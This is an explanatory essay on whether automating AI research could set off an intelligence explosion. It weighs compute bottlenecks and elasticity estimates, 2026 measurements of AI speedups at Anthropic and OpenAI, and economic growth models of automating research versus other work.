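In a reply to Erdil and Barnett, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson objects that economists usually estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. He adds that AI researchers can run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, which has no obvious equivalent in factories. Long-run elasticities also tend to be closer to one because firms have time to reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

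The manufacturing estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers and leave out the effect of having better ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher. The median guess was six times, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

Davidson's strongest argument is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This doesn't help if researchers must experiment near the scale of the largest models, because those models benefit from the better algorithms too. But Davidson notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power over the past decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen,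 apparently without slowing algorithmic progress. This is good evidence against an elasticity close to zero, at which extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, because the number of researchers was also growing.

Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. With equal weights, the ceiling would be at least 32 times today's pace, and the bottleneck would matter only late in an acceleration. At an elasticity of one there is no ceiling, but progress still may not keep accelerating. If researchers account for a third of research costs, ten times as many researchers would raise research output only 2.2-fold. Ho and Whitfill show that this cuts the effective return by two-thirds, so their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6. On these figures, a self-sustaining acceleration with fixed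 computing power requires either inputs that are better substitutes than Davidson expects or AI researchers so good that their number understates their contribution.

Davidson himself gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that, within a year and without new hardware, software improvements will have the same effect as increasing training compute at least 100,000-fold. Erdil and Barnett could accept most of that range.

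Some improvements may also be useful only in larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much measured progress could come from better data, or from a few algorithms that work best at large scale. If so, AI researchers could find excellent algorithms but have to wait for enough chips to use them. However, companies may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more chips each year, and they might look for different ones if the supply stopped growing.

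Progress is also limited by how much research can happen at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers work on it. The engineers have to find, install and test improvements, often in several rounds. AI researchers may coordinate more easily than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their results instantly. But if the ability to divide up research improves too slowly, automation could raise the growth rate of AI without making it keep rising. Trammell notes that this ability has barely been studied and can't be inferred from historical growth rates, because researchers were usually the scarcer input.

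### Chips and the wider economy

These bottlenecks are all tightest when the supply of chips is fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two further kinds of feedback that can relieve them. AI can speed up research on chips, and better chips can then run more AI researchers and more experiments. AI can also raise economic output, some of which pays for more research.

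These loops can accelerate growth even if software research alone could not. When Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors in a simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the simulation is more useful for showing how the loops reinforce each other than for predicting a date.

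The feedback condition can include these loops as well. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues derive, their contributions add to the software loop, which stands at about 0.57 on the rough calibration. Suppose the only addition is that better AI pays for more training compute, which raises ability as much as an equal proportional gain in efficiency does. The condition becomes:

0.57 + (response of spending to AI ability × 6.5) > 1

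Spending would have to rise by about 7 percent for each extra point on the index, which would be extraordinary for a whole economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Such a rise in spending is less far-fetched for an AI company, since revenue at these companies has grown about threefold a year, although investors still fund much of their spending. A few companies could keep this loop going for a while by attracting a larger share of the world's investment, but eventually the economy itself would have to grow faster.

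The added loops are also slower. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Building also needs permission, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Erdil and Barnett had already acknowledged that AI could relieve the shortage of computing power, but only if companies used it throughout the chip supply chain and probably in much of the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues' simulation requires far less automation outside software. If it is right, an acceleration could begin while most people's jobs had hardly changed.

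## Measured effects of AI on the pace of research

In 2026, AI wrote most of the new code at Anthropic, and AI agents at OpenAI ran for about three times as many hours as its researchers worked. This has probably sped up AI research. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of AI. A doubling is still within the limits of Erdil and Barnett's model, and public records of improvements in algorithms show no clear acceleration.

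### From more work to more results

Some of the 2026 data measure inputs, such as hours of AI labour. Others measure activity, such as lines of code or experiments, and a few measure results, such as discoveries or better models. A large rise in inputs or activity can produce a much smaller rise in results.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which the researcher spends 50 writing code, 20 deciding what to try and 30 waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 56 hours, and the researcher can finish about 1.8 times as many projects. Even instant coding would only double the pace. In a real case, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made one important calculation in the training of Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

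The extra work may also be worth less than the old work, since people usually do the most promising things first. Results also take time to appear. METR (2026) points out that progress in AI capabilities becomes visible only once a new model exists, and that this progress partly reflects human research and the computing power used in training.

### AI agents at OpenAI

An AI agent works through a task by itself, for instance by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts eight hours of agent running time as one agent-workday. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and by October the figure was $2,400, according to OpenAI's *Research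 acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

Success rates are a better measure of agents' work than running time, because an agent can run for eight hours and achieve nothing. In October, agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. Part of the rise could reflect researchers learning which tasks to hand over. If they also gave the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, the figures would understate the progress.

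AI agents' success rate varies a lot between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for serving models. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect the other, agents would complete both unaided only 20 percent of the time. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the first half of the year needed at least one human intervention.

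OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments each, reaching a record in August. But the company's computing power had also grown substantially, so agents may not have caused the increase. There is better evidence of their effect in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Traffic there fell, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. Agents seem to have removed a delay in getting technical help, though high-level planning remained a minimal part of their work.

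### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold rise nevertheless implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' productivity. A simple model shows how such an inference can work:

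research output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

Here s is the share of time a researcher spent coding before AI. Eight times as much code raises output 2.8-fold if s is one half and doubles it if s is one third.

The model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If research instead needed code and other work in fixed proportions, a researcher who spent half the time coding could at most double the amount of useful code, because the time saved on coding could at most double the time for other work. An eightfold rise seems to rule this out, unless much of the new code has little value. A reader of Kwa's post suggested something similar, that programmers can test more product ideas easily but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

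In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and objected to its sample size and the framing of its questions. It also noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

Anthropic tests each new model by having it make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible, a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

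Claude also did well in a less restricted project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

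AI has made less progress at choosing what to work on. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tentatively concludes that it can't. Anthropic sees some improvement in Claude's judgement. In 129 research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, its best model in April proposed a better next step 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for its best model the previous November. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, the results show progress between models but don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers.

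### Trials with researchers

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems, but it has become hard to run one. METR's first trial found that experienced programmers took 20 percent longer with AI tools in early 2025. A second began that August, but many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the second trial's results were unreliable and probably underestimated the speedup from AI, since the people who gained most from it were likely to stay away.

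METR then tried a design in which everybody uses AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing AI model further training. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group had achieved in eight:

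8 ÷ 4.4 = 1.8 times as fast

This is the best evidence that a better model speeds up research work, because people were randomly assigned to models. It compares one AI model with another, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. On the other hand, speeding up a script is the kind of well-defined problem that AI handles best. METR also counted only hours of active work, so the speed-up in elapsed time could differ.

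### Discoveries on the public record

If AI makes researchers more productive, discoveries should eventually come faster. In August METR looked for changes of pace in public records, treating January 2026 as the point from which an effect might be visible. It found a sharp acceleration in computer security, a likely one in mathematics, and no clear one in optimisation, which here means finding better algorithms. Some of the records are:

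| Record | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a data transfer tool | 9 | 36 by late June |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by early August |
| Security flaws in Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by mid-August |
| New combinatorics papers a month | 368 on average | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | Rising by about 50 rating points a year since 2013 | No sign of acceleration |

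AI found at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL. Its role in the Microsoft figures is less certain, since only about 1 percent of the 2026 reports credit AI. Counts of flaws can also overstate the importance of the discoveries. In the first half of 2026, newly recorded flaws rose by 45 percent over the previous six months, but those known to have been used in attacks rose by only 10 percent. That gap may narrow, because attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

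METR checked five well-known lists of open mathematics problems and found that AI had helped solve two of the problems, and half of a third, in 2026. It called this weak evidence of acceleration. AI may also need less expert guidance than before. METR quotes Anthropic's account of its result on the Riemann hypothesis, in which an employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. But METR adds that expertise can still matter in training the model, choosing the problem and checking the solution.

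Optimisation is the closest of the three fields to AI research. METR followed seven measures and found no change in pace comparable to those in security or mathematics. Some of the measures could hardly have shown a change yet. For example, the latest release of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, dated from 2025. METR still found the result puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost.

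The most relevant of the seven is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Because the hardware is fixed, faster training reflects better algorithms. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. By August, entrants had credited AI with five improvements, a fairly small share of the total. But progress became steadier after September 2025, perhaps because some people used AI without saying so.

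Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had given several reasons to be cautious about using the contest as evidence. AI models may have seen the winning ideas in their training data, the record omits failed ideas, and methods that help a tiny model may not help one a thousand times larger. Public versions of AI models may also be worse at this work than the versions companies use internally. Anthropic, for instance, limits how much Fable 5 will help outsiders develop leading language models.

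METR suggests that people may have spent more on AI for finding security flaws than for improving algorithms, or that AI companies keep their algorithms secret. If secrecy is the main reason, a large acceleration could be happening without appearing in any of these records.

### When checking and testing can't keep up

Speeding up one stage of research can create a backlog at the next. Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to limit progress.

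Sciences that depend on physical experiments can run into the same problem. A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a month still tests only ten if AI raises the number it thinks of from 12 to 20. The scientists can choose better hypotheses from the longer list, but the gain depends on how well they can tell which are promising.

The example illustrates Erdil and Barnett's point that research needs more than researchers. It applies less directly to AI research, where most experiments run on computers and agents need computing power but no laboratory to carry them out.

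### Whether AI models are improving faster

The most direct measure of results in AI research is how quickly the models improve. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures show a clear acceleration. The data fit best with separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

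The timing makes AI's own research work an unlikely cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change on its main index to April 2024, about a year before METR found that AI tools were slowing programmers down. A likelier cause is heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. The three measures also mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and this training works best.

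METR found evidence of a later acceleration in a review of Anthropic, for which it had access to internal data for about 11 weeks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help was much of the reason. If AI's help accounts for between half and all of the increase, it alone made progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

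Anthropic's own estimate is similar. The company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's private estimate was just below two and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay argued from the remaining graph that the data also fit a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, AI still helped, but a new class of model explains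 part of the apparent doubling.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining data

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and then goes through reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

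In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models:

| Period | Fall in loss a year | Fall in perplexity a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | about 2% |
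| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | about 14% |

Loss has therefore been falling about seven times as fast. This change is more surprising because, under the standard scaling laws relating loss to computing power, growing computing power by the same factor every year should reduce loss by less each year.

The factor of seven depends on a very slow earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from reinforcement learning and reasoning models. In *gw's Shortform*, on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had been failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved this, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once and the company had spare computing power to train larger models.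 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the first model after the break in similar terms.

Delayed research can explain a good part of the change. At the two fitted rates, loss fell by about 0.2 in total between 2022 and November 2026, an average of roughly 0.045 a year. The recent rate of 0.156 a year is about three and a half times that average, compared with seven times the earlier fitted rate. If delayed research is the main cause, progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up. A continued fall of 0.156 a year through 2027 would be much harder to explain without AI's help or much faster growth in computing power.

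The measurement is also in doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample is small. Newer models may also have trained on more code, which would help them predict OpenAI's code without improving their predictions of other text as much.

Even a correct measure of loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, mostly because o3 had more reinforcement learning. In 2026 the reverse seems to have happened, with a break in the trend of OpenAI's loss but no matching break in two broad capability indexes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative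 explanation is that models differ in how well they use long answers. A sevenfold change in the trend of loss therefore doesn't mean that AI is advancing seven times as fast.

### More computing power

Spending on computing power has also been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Growth like this would bring better models even if AI contributed nothing to research.

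Computing power can explain an acceleration, though, only if its growth has sped up. Suppose that a model's score rises by the same amount each time computing power doubles, and that a company's computing power goes from tripling each year to quadrupling. Tripling is about 1.6 doublings and quadrupling is 2, so progress would become about 26 percent faster. That is well short of the doubling in the pace of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic. A one-off move to a much larger model could explain more of the acceleration, as in dprkay's interpretation, but only for a time.

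An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power remains scarce. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week the computing power used in one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59 percent. About 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. Researchers evidently had other uses waiting for the chips, so extra computing power is valuable to them, but the episode can't show how much faster research would go with more AI labour and the same number of chips.

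### What remains of the bottleneck argument

In March 2025 Erdil and Barnett pointed out that software tools had already automated much of AI research without a dramatic acceleration. The evidence from Anthropic weakens that observation. If METR is right, partial automation has already raised the pace of progress at a leading company by at least half, although the company's computing power was also growing. This is evidence against a conclusion some readers might draw from their essay, that automated research would hardly matter to AI progress.

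Their actual model, in which scarce computing power limits the gain from extra researchers, allows for a speed-up of this size. With equal weights on researchers and computing power, and a fixed supply of chips, different elasticities of substitution give these increases in research output:

| Increase in research labour | Elasticity 0.7 (Erdil and Barnett) | Elasticity 0.9 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
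| 4-fold | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 3.7 | 7.5 | 10 |

If Anthropic's staff are right that AI makes them four times as productive, research should go about twice as fast under all three columns. No measurement so far is precise enough to distinguish a 1.8-fold speedup from a 2.0-fold one. The predictions differ clearly only when AI adds far more labour than it does now, so the 2026 data can't show whether the bottleneck is tight.

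The data support Erdil and Barnett's argument that a researcher's whole job is hard to automate. Agents at OpenAI do little high-level planning, and METR's staff found no use for the tests that AI designed. But large gains came while people were still making those decisions, so AI companies can speed up their research without automating the whole job. Whether the gains keep growing depends partly on how much AI can do once human judgement becomes the scarce input. The table doesn't account for this because it treats all research labour as alike.

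## Growth from automating research versus automating other work

In economists' models, AI speeds up growth much more reliably by automating production than by automating research alone. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view that most growth will come from automating work outside research. However, they also predicted that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully automate research, and that prediction is now in doubt. By late 2026, AI had proved famous theorems and was writing much of the leading laboratories' code, but it had hardly changed productivity in the wider economy.

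### Machines that build machines

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of growth models, starts from the familiar point that each extra machine adds less output than the last when the number of workers stays the same. This is why rich countries have depended for growth on technology that makes workers about 2 percent more productive each year.

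Suppose robots could do every job in production, while research carried on as before. Say that a dollar's worth of robots produces 50 cents of output a year, people invest 20 percent of output in more robots, and 5 percent of robots wear out each year. The stock of robots then grows by:

(0.20 × 0.50) − 0.05 = 5 percent a year

Output can keep growing at this rate without any new technology, because a shortage of workers never limits production. If better designs raise output to $1 for each dollar of robots, growth rises to 15 percent, and at $2 it reaches 35 percent. Steady technological progress, which produces steady growth today, would make growth accelerate in this economy. Workers' share of income would fall towards zero, though their wages could rise or fall.

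Land and other natural resources would slow this process. Their owners now receive less than 5 percent of income. If that share stays at 5 percent and machines receive almost all the rest, growth settles at a constant rate:

growth = TFP growth ÷ (1 − machines' share of income)

0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 16 percent a year

With machines' share at one third, the same formula gives growth of 1.2 percent. TFP growth is 0.8 percent in both cases, so growth could rise more than tenfold without any speed-up in research. This is about the strongest theoretical support Erdil and Barnett could have for their case for broad automation, but it requires robots that can do all physical work as well as office work.

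### Automating research alone

Suppose AI does all the research, but production still needs people. Better technology makes the economy richer, so it can afford more AI researchers. Whether growth explodes depends on the return to research, which here means the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent.

In semi-endogenous theory, population growth of 1 percent a year and the return of one third that Bloom and colleagues estimated produce long-run growth of only 0.33 percent a year. If machines do the research, effort grows with the whole economy, and the long-run rate is:

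growth = population growth × return ÷ (1 − return)

1 × (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 0.5 percent a year

Trammell and Korinek also cite a higher return of about three fifths, from Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as more people entered research. AI would avoid this problem, since a company can run many copies of its best model. With a return of three fifths, growth would be 1.5 percent, which is 50 percent faster than with the lower return but still slow. Growth would explode only if the return exceeded 1.

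The long-run rate leaves out a temporary boom that could be very large. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of chips has doubled about every ten months. After five more years at that pace, the chips could run 640 million virtual researchers, and total research effort, human and virtual combined, would be about 65 times today's.

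An effort elasticity of 0.2, which follows from Erdil and Barnett's figures, would eventually make output 2.3 times as high. Jones's elasticity of one third would make it four times as high. Both results include the effect of the investment that new ideas induce. Spread over 30 years, the gains would add roughly 3 to 5 percentage points a year to growth. The calculation assumes that every chip does research, so it gives an upper limit for that number of chips.

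The return could be higher or lower than past data suggest. AI researchers might work as large, closely connected systems instead of separate minds that communicate slowly, which would reduce duplication. But they might need information that only economic activity generates, as in learning by doing. Research could then go no faster than the economy supplied that information. In some models, automating research also weakens the incentive to do it, because inventors expect a rival to overtake them before they can recover their costs.

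Trammell and Korinek's main cases compare as follows:

| What AI automates | What still holds growth back | Effect on long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production only | Natural resources and the pace of research | Much faster |
| Research only | The number of workers in production | Modest, unless the return to research exceeds 1 |
| Both | Natural resources | Explosive for almost any return, until resources run short |

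Automated research might still make automated production possible. If AI systems designed the robots used in production, the resulting boom would depend on both the research and the robots. The models support Erdil and Barnett's claim about which kind of automation has the larger direct effect, but they don't show that an economy could fully automate production without automating research first.

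### Past growth, task by task

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use the long history of automation to estimate the effects of partial automation. They treat production as a list of tasks, each of which needs either people or machines. The tasks depend on one another. For example, a restaurant with an excellent kitchen but no waiters serves few meals. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links" and assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks.

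A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine costs no more than the worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. In their accounting:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

Baseline growth includes people getting better at given tasks and all other sources of TFP growth, such as better allocation of resources. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

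As machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the remaining ones. In the model this raises the productivity of labour by 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year. The actual increase was only 2.3 percent, which leaves −0.1 for baseline growth. With capital's share at 0.35, the equation is:

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + (0.35 × 3.6)

Machines' productivity at given tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the five industries that Jones and Tonetti studied separately, the gap ranged from 3.2 points in farming to 9.5 in computers. They calculate that if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, total factor productivity growth would have been 87 percent lower.

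These results are fragile. The gap was at least 5 points in the January 2026 draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper and at least 3 in the March version. If machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap for private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. The accounting also can't show how much growth came from R&D, since both research and factory experience can improve machines. It does suggest that growth came from using machines for more and more tasks, which fits Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on broad automation.

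### Why the last tasks matter so much

If weak links are important, extraordinary progress at a few tasks adds little to output. Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain from making machines infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changes:

output relative to today = [1 ÷ (1 − the tasks' share of GDP)]^(elasticity ÷ (1 − elasticity))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. They suppose that work a person could do remotely at a computer accounts for a third. The gains depend on the elasticity:

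| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All computer-based work | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The calculation leaves out the people who lose their jobs. If they moved into the remaining work, output would rise further. It also values a task by what the economy pays for it. This would badly understate the gain from research, because most of the benefits of research go to people who didn't pay for it. The table therefore gives better estimates for AI that writes business software than for AI that makes discoveries.

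Evidence from computers supports a low elasticity of substitution. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of US income that goes to computers fell from around 4.3 percent at the height of the dot-com boom to 3.0 percent. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, their share should have risen. But past computers did only parts of most jobs, so their history may be weak evidence about systems that can do a whole job.

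Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which machines take over tasks in both production and research. New ideas improve the machines, better machines raise output, and some of that output pays for more research. If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2 percent.

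In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The difference comes from the strength of the feedback, which is roughly:

(people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − elasticity)) ÷ output growth

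For private business, this is (0.5 + 2.4) ÷ 3, or about 1. For computers, it is (0.5 + 5.7) ÷ 3, or about 2. Growth explodes when the result is above 1. Even the slow simulation, at 0.95, would reach growth of 19 percent a year, but only after a very long transition.

The numbers were still changing in May, when Jones's slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) showed growth reaching 13 percent in the fast case. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from his work that the effect on growth will probably be small for ten or twenty years.

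### Research aimed at the bottlenecks

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objected to an earlier draft's assumption that new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whatever was holding back output. If software became almost free while wiring buildings stayed expensive, for example, a robot electrician would be very valuable.

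The large reward for automating the remaining tasks is a good reason to expect faster growth than in the slow simulation, but it doesn't guarantee success. Construction has been expensive for decades, yet its measured productivity has fallen. Success depends largely on whether the remaining tasks haven't been automated because nobody has seriously tried or because they are hard for any machine.

Coey also notes that the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it has no separate feedback in which AI improves AI. The model leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment in AI. It also assumes that either a person or a machine does a given task, though AI might make a person much more productive at a bottleneck task they still do.

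Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the model but expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. Tasks that need human labour would then no longer be the weak links, and growth would reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The post also objects that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

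Most of this disagreement is about when explosive growth would start. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines can do everything, but it may change little before then. Their results weaken the expectation that brilliant AI researchers alone would transform the economy. They equally weaken the expectation that automating most office work would cause explosive growth while the remaining jobs still need people.

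### Whether ordinary jobs come first

To predict the order in which work will be automated, Erdil and Barnett's essay for Epoch AI considers 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a US survey of occupations. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only 6 of them, including writing papers, applying for grants and teaching, and for only one of the five most important. The tasks they judged to need more included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes.

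They also had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 common research occupations and found a similar pattern. Much of the work required being physically present or using a computer in complicated ways. They inferred that AI would already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs by the time it could do all of this work.

The test is useful against the idea that research is pure thought, but it doesn't show whether research or other work would be automated first. That would require rating ordinary jobs in the same way, and a shop assistant or a builder would also fail many of the tests. Medical scientists are also a poor guide to AI researchers, who don't handle tissue samples. Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in which "scientists and researchers" were the most exposed to language models of 11 groups. Exposure means that AI could affect the work, which is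 much weaker than being able to do the whole job.

Critics of the essay have given several reasons why AI research in particular could be automated early. One is that the first capable AI workers may be expensive to run, so companies would use them where people cost the most. If an AI worker cost $200,000 a year, a company would save money by replacing a researcher who earned $500,000 but not a bookkeeper who earned $60,000. Imas notes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that firms are much more likely to automate when labour costs rise.

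Failure also does less harm in AI research than in surgery, because a laboratory can try a hundred ideas and keep the best. Few laws require a person to do the research, as they may in medicine. AI companies know their own research better than any other job, and have years of code and experiments to train models on. These are strong arguments that AI research is easier to automate than other work, but most of them don't apply to a biology laboratory, where experiments are slow and someone has to handle the samples.

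### What had happened by late 2026

AI's most impressive results by late 2026 were in research. It had proved major open theorems and was writing most of Anthropic's new code. In the wider economy, *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) found signs of higher productivity in November but called them "debatable and not large".

Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the investment went on imports. Including the stock market boom that accompanied the construction raised the estimate to about 0.6 percent, with unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. These gains come from extra spending, so they would have appeared even if the data centres had done no useful work.

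Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, using data up to about June. They thought the recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes that predated the spread of generative AI. They also found that AI had small and mixed effects on the labour market, and reported that most firms used it lightly or not at all.

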